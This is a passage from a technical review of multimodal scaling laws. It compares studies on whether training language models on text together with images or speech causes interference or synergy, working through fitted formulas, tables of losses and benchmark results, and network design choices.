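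Reading the table as perplexities still leaves a problem, because the table lists an E of 0.16 for code and perplexity can't be lower than 1. These constants are therefore unreliable for calculating losses or the size of the benefit of joint training in nats.

The confusion also affects the barrier, because averaging perplexities is different from averaging losses. Suppose the speech specialist has a perplexity of 4 and the text specialist has one of 16, for an average of 10. A joint model that exactly matched both would have the same average loss as the specialists, but that loss corresponds to a perplexity of 8, so the model would seem to have crossed the barrier without any synergy.

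Whether this affected the test depends on how Aghajanyan and colleagues combined the joint model's speech and text results, which they don't specify. Such an error wouldn't explain why interference declined with size, but it could make the crossing appear too early.

### One modality can stall while the other improves

Joint models often improved on one modality while making no progress on the other, which didn't show in the average over both modalities. In one run, a model with 2.7 billion parameters made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps, or roughly 15 billion tokens, while the average still improved smoothly.

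Larger models stalled less often. This independently supports the idea that extra capacity reduces interference, although it doesn't show that the modalities help each other. Larger models also had more spikes in the size of their training updates, a sign of instability. The spikes were most common in large models trained on pairs of modalities whose capacity term shrank slowly.

Some of the interference may have come from the training settings. The main experiments all used one million tokens per batch, and the joint runs reused the settings from the single-modality runs. But when Aghajanyan and colleagues varied the batch size in a separate set of runs, the best size differed between pairs of modalities. With better settings, some pairs might have reached synergy at a smaller model size than the law predicts.

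## Do later scaling laws find that interference gives way to synergy?

Later scaling laws mostly do not show interference giving way to synergy. None of the laws for text and images shows that images hurt performance on plain text in small models and help it in large ones. Two include a penalty for text, one shows a small benefit, and two lack the text-only baseline needed to tell.

The laws also differ on the effect of joint training as scale grows without limit, mostly because they use different formulas. The 2023 law implies a lasting benefit, while the later laws imply either no effect on text or a lasting penalty.

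### A penalty that shrinks but never changes sign

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted their law to 268 MoE runs at six model sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, with up to 150 billion tokens per run. They trained some models on text, images or audio alone. They trained others on text with 5% to 25% images or audio, or on one of several even splits and three-way mixtures. The images always came with captions, so even the image-only models learned some text.

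Their law gives joint training two ways to affect a modality:

L = E + A/[N·exp(c(1 − h))]ᵃ + B/[D·exp(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)]ᵇ

Here D is the number of tokens of the target modality, h is that modality's share of all training tokens, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two modalities. The capacity-sharing coefficient c changes the effective number of parameters, and the transfer coefficients v₁ and v₂ change the effective amount of data. Negative values mean interference and positive values mean synergy. The full law also discounts repeated data, so repeating a set of images endlessly helps only about as much as one extra pass over fresh images.

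The fit could have produced positive or negative values, and all five were negative. The capacity coefficients were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. Transfer was −0.558 from vision to text and −0.583 from text to vision.

If half the training tokens are text and half are captioned images, the joint model does as well on text as a text-only model with 79% of its parameters and 76% of its text. Both exponents for text are 0.34, so the loss term for model size is about 8% larger than in text-only training, and the term for data is about 10% larger. The table shows how this penalty changes if each term starts at 0.2 nats, a value chosen for illustration.

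| Growth in model and data | Each term, text only (nats) | Penalty from images (nats) | Penalty as a share of both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.200 | 0.036 | 9% |
| 10× | 0.091 | 0.017 | 9% |
| 100× | 0.042 | 0.008 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 0.019 | 0.003 | 9% |

As scale increases, the penalty shrinks in nats but remains the same share of the loss that scaling can still remove. Cancelling it would take about a quarter more parameters and a third more text at any scale. Scaling cannot turn the penalty into a benefit under this law, which treats both coefficients as constants, because both are negative.

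The steady 9% comes from the formula, which places the interaction inside the two shrinking terms, although the negative signs come from the data. If interference were giving way to synergy, the coefficients should have moved towards zero as larger models entered the fit. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law as they added larger models, neither text coefficient moved steadily towards zero, though the estimates fluctuated.

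The evidence for capacity sharing is stronger than the evidence for transfer. Removing the capacity coefficients raised the law's average error by 38%. Removing the transfer coefficients left the average almost unchanged, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. In another set of runs, Khandelwal and colleagues kept text at 100 billion tokens and replaced some of the images with audio, which should interfere less with text. Text loss stayed flat, but the fitted coefficients imply that text's data term should have fallen by about 3%, which may be too little to notice.

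The MoE design didn't separate the modalities either, since text and image tokens went to nearly the same experts in nearly the same proportions, especially in the larger models. This may be partly because training rewarded spreading tokens evenly across the experts.

Khandelwal and colleagues also predicted the losses of three runs that they had left out of the fit, and eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6%. The largest of these models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, 92.5% of them text. With so little other data, the law implies that interference adds less than 0.01 nats to the text loss. Its prediction of that loss was off by 0.06 nats, so the run barely tests interference with text. It tests interference with vision much better, because interference should add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 nats to the vision loss and the prediction was off by less than 0.01.

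### Text helps with captions but not with generating images

The vision loss combines predicting a caption from an image and predicting an image from a caption. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the vision terms for each task, transfer from text was +0.400 for predicting captions, which they call image understanding, and −0.716 for image generation. The positive value isn't surprising, since captions are text and a model trained only on captioned images has to learn its English from them.

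For captions, then, the law allows interference to give way to synergy. The refit kept the capacity coefficient of −0.85, so when half the tokens are text, the size term rises by about 24% and the data term falls by about 10%. Text helps with captions only if the data term is more than about 2.4 times the size term, as it might be for a large model trained on few captions. Enlarging the model alone moves training towards synergy, while adding captions alone moves it towards interference, as in the multilingual law ATLAS.

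If model and data grow at the same rate, training ends in interference or synergy depending on whether the model-size term or the vision-data term shrinks faster. The exponent for vision data is 0.51. The paper lists the exponent for model size as 0.50 in its main table, which leads to interference, and as 0.57 in an appendix, which leads to synergy. In both cases the effect on the loss eventually fades to zero, so we can learn little from this about the long run.

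### A text penalty that larger models don't outgrow

The other two held-out runs continued training a text-only model on mixed data. When 80% of the new data was text, the predicted text loss was off by only 1%. When 20% was text, the model's text loss was 0.19 nats higher than predicted. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that the model needed more training to recover. Their law counts the total tokens from each modality, so it can't account for when images are added during training.

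Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, built a law around timing. They trained dense models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, each with an image encoder that had already been through training of its own. Some models got images from the start and others only after a period of text-only training. The law for a model of fixed size is

L = E + A/Mᵃ ± S·ρ(R)·Φ

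M is the effective amount of data, which depends on exchange rates between the modalities. For text loss, each token from captioned-image data (a caption token) counted as 0.438 text tokens. For caption loss, each text token counted as only 0.013 caption tokens, so it took about 77 text tokens to replace one caption token. Khandelwal and colleagues' coefficient of +0.400 amounts to only about 0.05 image tokens per text token in a mixture that is 90% text, so it is much less favourable than it looks next to 0.013.

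The last term is the distribution shift, the effect of moving the model from one kind of data towards another. R is the share of multimodal tokens in the mixed stage of training. ρ(R) = kR/(kR + 1 − R) rises from 0 to 1 as R rises, and Φ rises from 0 to 1 as mixed training goes on. The term has a plus sign for text loss and a minus sign for caption loss, so a larger share of captions makes the model worse at text and better at captions.

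Captions therefore help the model's performance on text by acting as extra data, and hurt it by pulling the model away from text. The benefit shrinks as training continues, but the harm levels off at a fixed number of nats. The next table shows the formula's results using the values that Liew and colleagues fitted for their 300-million-parameter model, with captions making up 45% of the tokens from the start. The baseline is a text-only model trained on the same amount of text.

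| Total training tokens | Benefit from extra data (nats) | Penalty from the shift (nats) | Net effect on text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.068 | 0.053 | −0.015 |
| 56 billion | 0.023 | 0.056 | +0.032 |
| 560 billion | 0.006 | 0.057 | +0.052 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.058 | +0.058 |

Here synergy gives way to interference as the data grows, which is the reverse of the competition barrier. The 56-billion-token row is well supported, since the formula gives a text loss of 3.411 for the joint model and Liew and colleagues measured 3.410. The top row is at the edge of the law's range, because the law does not cover roughly the first 10 billion tokens of early-fusion training. The bottom two rows are extrapolations.

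Web pages with images among the text harm text performance less than captioned images do. For the same 45% share, the fitted values imply a lasting text penalty of 0.024 nats for these web pages, compared with 0.058 for captioned images.

The capacity argument suggests that larger models might reduce the penalty for text. Liew and colleagues tested this by letting the shift S shrink as a power of model size N. For captions the exponent was 0.5, so the shift halves each time the model becomes four times as large. For text it was 0.02, which they set to zero. An exponent of zero means the penalty never shrinks as models grow, whereas 0.02 would let it vanish at unlimited size. The difference matters only in theory, because at 0.02, halving the penalty would take a model about a quadrillion times larger.

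A more serious problem is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Liew and colleagues fitted the law at a constant rate, but developers normally lower the rate towards the end of training. When Liew and colleagues lowered it, models trained on little text recovered a substantial part of their text deficit, and under the extended formula this recovery grows with model size. The text penalty may therefore be less permanent and more dependent on model size than the main law implies.

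### Larger models gain less from late fusion

Liew and colleagues also compared early and late fusion directly. They gave every model about 31 billion text tokens and 25 billion caption tokens, and varied how much of the text came before the first image. Because every run used the same data, the effective amount of data was also the same, so under the law, any difference between runs comes from the shift.

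Later fusion lowered caption loss and raised text loss, as predicted. The most extreme schedule had no text in its second stage, and the model's text loss rose to 6.31 nats at 300 million parameters, far outside the range the text law covers. The next most extreme schedule, with 78% captions in the second stage, is a fairer comparison with early fusion.

| Model size | Late fusion's advantage on captions (nats) | Late fusion's penalty on text (nats) |
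|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 1 billion | 0.063 | 0.133 |

The advantage on captions fell by 37%, while the text penalty hardly changed. Scaling with the square root of model size predicts a fall of about 50%, so the advantage shrank a little more slowly than that. At 300 million parameters, early fusion needed about 39 billion extra caption tokens to catch up with the most extreme late schedule, compared with about 23 billion at 1 billion parameters.

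Late fusion's shrinking advantage isn't evidence of synergy, because neither side of this comparison is a unimodal baseline. It does show that including text in the mixture hurts larger models less on captions. Khandelwal and colleagues similarly find that the capacity penalty for vision shrinks at nearly the same rate.

The lower caption loss also did not consistently lead to better answers about images. Liew and colleagues turned each answer option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the correct one the highest probability. At 1 billion parameters, the most extreme late schedule had a caption loss 0.095 nats lower than early fusion, but it scored 68.4% on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, while early fusion scored 70.6%. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, it scored 42.1% against 41.3% for early fusion. Across the two model sizes, caption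 loss had no consistent relation to accuracy on any of the three vision benchmarks.

Scores on text benchmarks, by contrast, mostly followed text loss. Liew and colleagues suggest that questions about images require both language and vision, so a gain in one at the expense of the other may not help. They conclude that early fusion is the better choice for large models. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two model sizes and one run per schedule, but it is a good reason not to assume that lower vision loss means greater ability.

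### A shrinking gap isn't a synergy threshold

Shukor and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern, which has led to some confusion. They trained 457 models, mostly on a mixture of 45% captioned images, 45% web pages with images and 10% plain text. At small sizes, models without a separate image encoder did better than models with one, but the gap closed as the models grew. Average loss fell with compute at almost the same rate for both designs, with exponents of −0.0492 and −0.0494.

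*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* interprets this convergence as a hint of a "synergy threshold" at scale. That goes too far, because every model in the comparison was trained on text and images together. Two joint designs can converge whether both are worse or both are better than a text-only model.

The law that Shukor and colleagues fitted can't show whether interference gives way to synergy either, because it is the standard law, fitted separately to each design and mixture, with no interaction term. It predicted the losses of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.55%, which is good evidence that joint models scale smoothly but not that the modalities help each other.

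E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale, is very poorly determined even with hundreds of models. For average loss, E was 1.904 without an image encoder and 1.891 with one. Across four mixtures, it ranged from 1.84 to 1.97. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.34 that Shukor and colleagues found in E when they refitted the law to random resamples of their runs.

Their most direct evidence on text comes from a side experiment with models of about 1.7 billion parameters. They raised the image resolution, which increased the number of image tokens, and kept the number of text tokens the same. Performance improved on captions but got worse on plain text, which shows interference, though they tested only one model size.

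They also compared training from scratch with starting from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and web pages. Text pretraining thus gave only a small head start on captions, which fits the very low exchange rate that Liew and colleagues found.

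### Two formulas can fit equally well

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture itself into the law. Their simpler version is

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^g₁ + C₂h₂^g₂ + C₃h₃^g₃) + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the shares of plain text, captioned images and web pages with images, and D is the total number of tokens. The mixture has a separate term that contains neither N nor D, so a worse mixture raises the loss by the same number of nats at every scale, even in the limit of infinite scale. In a more flexible version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so its effect can change with scale.

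Shukor, Bethune and colleagues fitted both versions to models with 106 to 932 million parameters and used them to predict results for models with 2.3 and 8 billion. The average errors were 0.62% for the simple version and 0.58% for the flexible one. Mixtures chosen with the two versions also performed about equally well. Over a nearly 80-fold range of model sizes, an effect that changes with scale was therefore almost indistinguishable from one that doesn't.

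This is reassuring for a developer who wants a good mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. But it is a problem for forecasting much larger models, because the best-fitting formula may fit better by only a few hundredths of a percentage point and still have the wrong limit.

### A small benefit for text

Only one of the later scaling-law studies finds that training on images helps a model predict plain text. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained MoE models on up to 250 billion text tokens, with 10, 20 or 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens. They estimated how much compute each data mixture needed to match the text loss of text-only training.

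| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Compute spent on text | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% less | 4.7% more |
| 20 | 8.5% less | 9.8% more |
| 30 | 10.1% less | 16.9% more |

Training on images reduced the text compute needed to reach the same performance, but by less than the compute used on the images. Adding images therefore helps a developer who is short of text, but not one who is short of compute.

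The percentages are the same at every loss level because of the formula. Wu and colleagues fitted

L = E + (K/C)ᵇ

where C is the compute spent on text. They let K vary with the mixture but required E and b to be the same for all of them. The saving therefore can't grow or shrink with scale as a percentage, and in nats it must fade to zero. They also used training loss instead of loss on held-out data, and each mixture could use a different model size, so the saving isn't guaranteed for a fixed model and a fixed amount of text. With the text fixed, average scores on 16 text benchmarks were broadly similar across mixtures.

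The result need not contradict Liew and colleagues, whose fitted values for web pages with images also imply a small benefit. By their formula, adding about 9 billion tokens from such pages to 31 billion text tokens would lower text loss by about 0.007 nats. With ten times as many of both, adding the pages would instead raise text loss by about 0.005 nats.

### Where the formulas end up

The laws make the following predictions for unlimited parameters and data.

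| Law | Effect of joint training at the limit | What the experiments measured | What the formula adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | A lasting benefit, averaged over both modalities | Falling interference, and one crossing at 30 billion parameters | A constant benefit that scale can't reduce |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | None | Interference between text and captioned images, up to 8.3 billion parameters | A penalty that stays a fixed share of each shrinking term |
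| Liew and colleagues | A lasting penalty on text, none on captions | A steady text gap and a shrinking caption gap between mixtures, up to 3.5 billion parameters | A text penalty that levels off as data grows and ignores model size |
| Shukor and colleagues | No answer | A shrinking gap between two joint designs | No interaction term |
| Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, simple version | A lasting difference between mixtures | Differences between mixtures, with tests up to 8 billion parameters | A mixture term that ignores model size and data |
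| Wu and colleagues | None | A small saving in text compute | The same percentage saving at every scale |

For plain text, the effect of training on other modalities most plausibly shrinks to zero with scale, because unlimited capacity would remove the interference and no training data can lower the entropy of the text. But Khandelwal and colleagues assumed this in their formula, so the formula's good fit isn't evidence that the effect disappears.

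The limit also matters less for forecasts than the next few factors of ten in scale, and the laws disagree there too. If model size and data both grow 100-fold, the law from Khandelwal and colleagues predicts that the text penalty falls almost fivefold. The law from Liew and colleagues predicts that it stays about the same or grows. The law from Wu and colleagues predicts no penalty when the compute used for text is held fixed, and images keep saving the same percentage of that compute as scale increases.

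Some of the disagreement may be real, because the experiments differ. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their models to generate images, which seems to cause most of the interference between text and vision. Liew and colleagues used images only as input, but their penalty is largest for captions, which are short and unlike ordinary prose. Wu and colleagues also included web pages with images and kept the multimodal share below a quarter. Any of these choices could change the sign of such a small effect. With 25% captioned images, the law of Khandelwal and colleagues implies a text penalty of only about 0.03 nats for a model whose loss could still fall by 0.6 nats.

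## Which modality helps which, and what decides it?

Training on text helps models with images much more reliably than training on images helps them with text. Four studies from 2026 tested this by training many models and changing one thing at a time. The effect of images on text was often so small that the choice of images or the layout of the network could determine whether images helped or hurt, which helps explain why the scaling laws disagree. Wu and colleagues report one benefit for text that grows with model size, but their full results support the benefit and not its growth.

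Three of the four studies come from overlapping teams at Meta. Two of those teams trained nearly the same 2.3-billion-parameter network on the same web text and stock photographs, so any finding they share is closer to one result than two.

### Text helps images more than images help text

Tong and colleagues trained a model on each of the 24 possible mixtures of text and images, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data lowered the image loss and made generated pictures match their prompts better. Adding images to a fixed amount of text hardly changed perplexity, which improved slightly on web text like the training data and worsened slightly on Notes, an internal Meta collection that resembled the training data less.

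For *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers from Meta and Oxford kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Text may help models draw better pictures by improving their understanding of the written prompts used in picture benchmarks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the image loss fell even when the models generated pictures without any prompt. Scores on questions about images also rose, especially on questions that require outside knowledge or reading text and charts.

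Adding text also made those runs up to five times longer, but text helped even when the total stayed at one trillion tokens. When the researchers raised the share of text from 10% to 70%, the average score on image questions rose from 32.7 to 38.1, even though the models saw only a third as much visual data. At 90% text, the score fell to 35.8. Tong and colleagues' question-answering experiment fits this pattern. In it, 80 billion tokens of general data helped more than 80 billion extra tokens of visual questions, and plain web text was one of the kinds of data that worked.

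Both teams normally used image tokens from SigLIP 2, an encoder already trained on images paired with text. That training might have made images and text unusually compatible, but the pattern was the same when the Meta and Oxford researchers used raw pixels.

The Meta and Oxford researchers also tested image understanding and image generation separately, by keeping one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and adding a second kind.

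| Added data | Effect on text | Effect on understanding | Effect on generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better | Better |
| Images to describe | Slightly worse | – | Much better |
| Images to generate | Little change | Little change | – |

The experiments on transfer between the two visual tasks started from a model already trained on 50 billion text tokens, so those two results don't strictly come from training from scratch.

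Real photographs make it hard to say exactly what transfers, so the researchers also used about a million computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. They removed one concept, such as yellow or "behind and to the right", from either the describing task or the drawing task and left it in the other. Models that had only described a colour or shape could not draw it, and models that had only drawn it could not answer questions about it. Spatial relations, sizes and counts transferred from describing to drawing, but only counts transferred in the other direction, and only slightly.

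However, drawing did give the models a head start, despite the apparent lack of transfer. When the researchers later trained the models on questions about the missing colour or shape, those that had already drawn it learned much faster than those that had never encountered it, and their average accuracy over the training period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Describing a colour gave no such head start in drawing it. An unchanged benchmark score can therefore miss something useful that a model has learned, although we can't tell from a test with five kinds of concept in toy scenes how often this happens with real images.

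### Are captions the problem, or images?

Tong and colleagues argue that most of the harm to text comes from captions, and little from vision itself. Captions are short and formulaic, so a model trained on many of them shifts towards a style that is rare in ordinary web text. This would explain why captioned images hurt text slightly in their trillion-token runs while raw video did not.

They also measured how far each set of captions was from web text, by using a language model to convert samples to lists of numbers and comparing the averages. The distance was 0.196 for web captions, 0.215 for stock photo captions and 0.286 for captions written by an AI model. Text performance was worse with the more distant captions, especially on Notes. Three sets of captions can't establish much on their own, but the result agrees with Liew and colleagues, who found that captioned images hurt text performance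 more than web pages containing images did.

The Meta and Oxford researchers instead emphasise how complex the images are. They trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion visual tokens, mostly from uncaptioned images that the models learned to generate, and compared them with a model trained on the text alone. They used seven kinds of images, from plain coloured backgrounds to natural photographs.

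| Images added to web text | Change in text perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Their explanation is that joint training always has some synergy, but complex images use up so much of the network's capacity that competition outweighs it. Random noise doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is about as complex as an image can be in information terms but contains almost nothing a model can learn. The outcome may therefore depend on how much learnable structure the images have.

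A plain blue square also seems unlikely to teach a model anything about English. The improvement more likely comes from some effect on the training process, such as reduced overfitting to the text. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but a benefit of this kind isn't evidence that images can replace scarce text.

The same problem affects some of the evidence that text helps images. Artificial "text" made of single letters repeated a few times lowered the image loss more than real web text did. A lower image loss therefore doesn't show that a model has learned about the visual world by reading. The gains on questions that require knowledge are better evidence that it has.

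The two teams also found opposite effects on text. Tong and colleagues found that raw video and stock photographs slightly improved perplexity on web text, while the Meta and Oxford researchers found that both made it slightly worse. The experiments differ in the length of the video runs, the video data, the use of captions and several training settings, and any of these might explain the results.

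But the differences are tiny. At a perplexity of 16, which is typical of the Meta and Oxford researchers' longer runs, a change of 0.075 is less than 0.005 nats. Even the improvement from plain backgrounds is only about 0.013 nats. The researchers also used the same random seed for every run, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. In networks of this design, the effect of natural images on text is close to zero, and nobody has shown convincingly whether it is positive or negative.

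### Which parts of the network should the modalities share?

The layout of the network matters more than the choice of images. Each layer has an attention part, which lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and contains most of the parameters. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a consistent range. Text and image tokens can share each part or have separate copies.

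The Meta and Oxford researchers compared these options using the pairings that had shown the most synergy: web text with plain backgrounds, and photographs with repeated letters.

| Parts with separate copies | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward, attention and final normalisation | About 0 | About 0 |

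Negative numbers mean that joint training beat the single-modality model. When the modalities shared everything, even plain backgrounds made the model worse at text. Giving each modality its own feed-forward parts turned this harm into a benefit, but most of the benefit disappeared when attention was separate too. The last row is a check, since two networks that share almost nothing should do about as well as two specialists.

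This experiment deliberately used very simple data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to ordinary training. But separate feed-forward parts also helped with real data. In Tong and colleagues' comparison, they lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, or by about 0.05 nats. That is roughly ten times the effect of natural photographs. The network with separate parts had more parameters in total (2.3 billion versus 1.5 billion), but each token passed through the same number, so the amount of computation hardly changed.

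This may explain one conflict with the scaling laws. Khandelwal and colleagues' law has a negative coefficient for transfer from text to image generation, meaning that text makes image generation worse, while both Meta teams found that text helps. In Khandelwal and colleagues' models, text and image tokens went to nearly the same experts, so the modalities shared most of the network. Text also made image generation worse in the fully shared network in the table. The studies measured image loss differently, though, so network design may be only part of the explanation.

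MoE networks do not always mix the modalities like this. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 large experts, whereas Tong and colleagues examined a model with 256 small ones, with each token using 16. Many of the 256 specialised in text or images, meaning that tokens of one modality used them more than three times as often as tokens of the other. More experts specialised in text than in images, although training encouraged the model to use all of them equally. Using more, smaller experts also lowered the loss for both modalities with the same compute, so the size of the experts may determine how well MoE prevents interference.

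### Reserving capacity for vision

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked whether vision needs its own parameters or just a larger network. They trained every part from scratch and counted the compute for every training stage, including any separate training of an image encoder. Their models read images but didn't generate them. The next table compares different ways of adding 0.4 billion parameters to a 1.7-billion-parameter network.

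| Where the extra parameters went | Which tokens used them | Image questions (%) | Text benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra parameters | – | 39.0 | 50.7 |
| Wider main network | All | 38.6 | 51.3 |
| Separate image encoder | Images | 44.4 | 49.7 |
| First eight layers | Images | 45.0 | 50.4 |
| First eight layers, as a separate branch | All | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| Last eight layers | Images | 35.1 | 49.8 |

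Making the whole network larger helped only with text. Text made up about 70% of the training data and image tokens had no loss of their own, so training probably shaped the new parameters mainly for text. Reserving the same number of parameters for image tokens improved image scores by about six points, but only when those parameters were in the early layers. Brown and colleagues suggest that image tokens benefit most from separate processing while they are still close to raw pixels.

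An encoder trained separately on images had no advantage over one trained together with the rest of the network. Giving the separate encoder up to about six times as much training, without counting the extra compute, made it better at recognising objects but did not make the final model better at answering questions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tong and colleagues, whose model had mostly text experts in its early layers and more vision experts in later ones. The likely reason is that their image tokens came from SigLIP 2, which had already done the early visual processing. In Brown and colleagues' encoder-free models, the main network had to do that processing.

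They also disagree with Shukor and colleagues, who found that models without an encoder did as well as models with one, or slightly better. Brown and colleagues give two reasons for the different results. Shukor and colleagues may have set the encoder's learning rate too low, and they fitted their scaling laws to a loss averaged over plain text, web pages and captions. The two designs do about equally well on text, so averaging obscures the difference between them. On captions alone, models with an encoder have lower loss, and caption loss also tracks scores on image questions.

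This matters for forecasts because the advantage of reserved capacity didn't fade with size. At five sizes from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, a model without an encoder needed about three times as much compute to match one with an encoder. This factor should have fallen if larger networks had room for both modalities. Brown and colleagues enlarged the encoder with the main network, so they didn't test whether a small, fixed amount of vision capacity would be enough. Their study also lacks a model trained only on images, so it shows how to keep text from harming vision but not whether text helps vision.

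### Vision needs more data, and language more parameters

Even when the modalities don't interfere, they may need models of different sizes. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets and worked out which size gave the lowest loss for text and which for images. They then fitted curves to show how the best model size and amount of data grow with compute, C.

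| Network and modality | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, text | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Dense, images | C^0.37 | C^0.63 |
| MoE, text | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
| MoE, images | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |

By default, the models they call dense still have separate feed-forward parts for text and images.

In a dense network, model size and data should grow at about the same rate for text, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, but for images data should grow faster than model size. Dividing the data exponent by the size exponent shows that the amount of data suited to a model with N parameters grows as N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images. The ratio of image data to text data therefore grows as N^0.57. It rises 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

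This would make dense joint models less efficient as they grow, because a developer would have to give the model too few images for its size or train it on text for longer than is efficient. With the MoE exponents, the ratio grows about 5-fold by 100 billion parameters and 10-fold by a trillion, counting only the parameters that each token uses. MoE narrows the gap mainly by increasing the need for text data rather than reducing the need for image data. All these figures are long extrapolations, since Tong and colleagues compared joint models with specialists only up to 10²¹ operations, about a six-hundredth of what Chinchilla used.

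At that budget, text still helped image generation. Tong and colleagues measured picture quality with FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The dense joint model scored 39.3, against 41.5 for a dense model trained only to generate images from text. The advantage was much smaller for MoE models, with 39.2 for the joint model and 39.8 for the image-only one. One possible reason is that a better network has less to gain from text, but a single comparison isn't enough to establish that.

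Wu and colleagues found quite different exponents. In their MoE models, the best model size for text grew with compute C as C^0.65, and the best amount of data only as C^0.35. For multimodal data, the size exponent fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as multimodal tokens rose from 10 to 30 per 100 text tokens. By this measure, the best model size for multimodal data also grows faster with compute than the best amount of data does.

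The two results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different losses. Wu and colleagues' models only read images, so their "multimodal" loss is the loss on the words in captions and web pages, which is largely a language task. Tong and colleagues measured the loss on generating images. This can't explain why the exponents for plain text also differ, so training settings must matter too. Wu and colleagues used training loss and never lowered the learning rate, while Tong and colleagues used held-out loss and lowered the rate over each run. The claim that vision needs more data is therefore best limited to image generation.

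### Does it help to start with images early?

The Meta and Oxford researchers also varied when they added images to the training data. In runs of one trillion tokens, they trained on text alone for the first 0 to 800 billion tokens and then switched to an even mixture of text and visual data. The later the switch, the worse the models did on nearly all the visual tests. But a later switch also reduced the amount of visual data, from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion, so we can't tell from this experiment whether timing was the cause.

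Two other comparisons changed when images were introduced but kept the amount of visual data the same. In the Meta and Oxford researchers' largest runs, a model that got images from the start scored 41.4 on image questions, while one that got them only in the last 40% of training scored 40.7. The first model was also better at text, with a perplexity of 11.97 compared with 12.25. Brown and colleagues found that delaying images until 25–75% of the way through training lowered scores on image questions.

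Models that start with a lot of text training seem to rely on text. In separate runs with the same amount of multimodal training, the Meta and Oxford researchers found that models with more prior text training paid less attention to image tokens and had weaker activity in the parts reserved for images. They call this "vision laziness". It is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but the experiments don't establish that.

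### Did any benefit grow with scale?

The largest models in the Meta and Oxford researchers' study had 13.5 billion parameters, used 1.5 billion of them for each token, and trained on two trillion tokens. They were all joint models, with no text-only or image-only model of the same size for comparison, so no one can calculate how much joint training helped or whether it helped more than in the smaller runs.

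The closest available comparison is between two mixtures that the researchers used at both sizes. The balanced mixture had 50% text, 25% images to describe and 25% images to generate. The text-heavy one had 70%, 25% and 5%. The table shows how results changed from the balanced mixture to the text-heavy one.

| Measure | 2.3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 13.5 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |
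|---|---|---|
| Text loss (nats, lower is better) | −0.019 | −0.025 |
| Text benchmarks (points) | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Image questions (points) | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Pictures matching prompts, GenEval | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| Pictures matching prompts, DPG-Bench | +0.065 | +0.013 |

In the larger models, the advantage of the text-heavy mixture was greater for text, about the same for image questions and smaller on one of the two picture benchmarks. The text gains are expected because the text-heavy models saw 40% more text. Only the larger models were MoE networks, so the columns differ in architecture as well as size. The study shows that its recipe still works at the larger size, which is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that synergy grows with scale. The researchers write that the balance between synergy and competition might change in models with more than a trillion parameters.

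Wu and colleagues did have text-only baselines at every model size, and they report that the benefit grows with size. They tested the models on SpatialEval, a benchmark that includes questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. On those questions, models trained on 250 billion text tokens plus 75 billion multimodal tokens did better than models trained on the text alone, and their charts show the gap widening between 71 million and 3 billion active parameters.

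The scores across the whole text version of SpatialEval look different. Wu and colleagues trained three joint models at each size, with 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, and averaging their scores reduces the noise.

| Active parameters | Text only (%) | Average of three joint models (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2 | 28.0 | −0.2 |
| 128 million | 27.9 | 27.3 | −0.6 |
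| 340 million | 26.4 | 32.6 | +6.2 |
| 590 million | 29.9 | 36.0 | +6.1 |
| 874 million | 32.7 | 35.3 | +2.7 |
| 3 billion | 36.0 | 39.6 | +3.6 |

The benefit appears between 128 and 340 million parameters and does not grow further after that. The two smallest models score only a little above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, so they have little spatial ability for images to improve. A comparison of only the smallest and largest models would make the benefit seem to grow steadily with scale.

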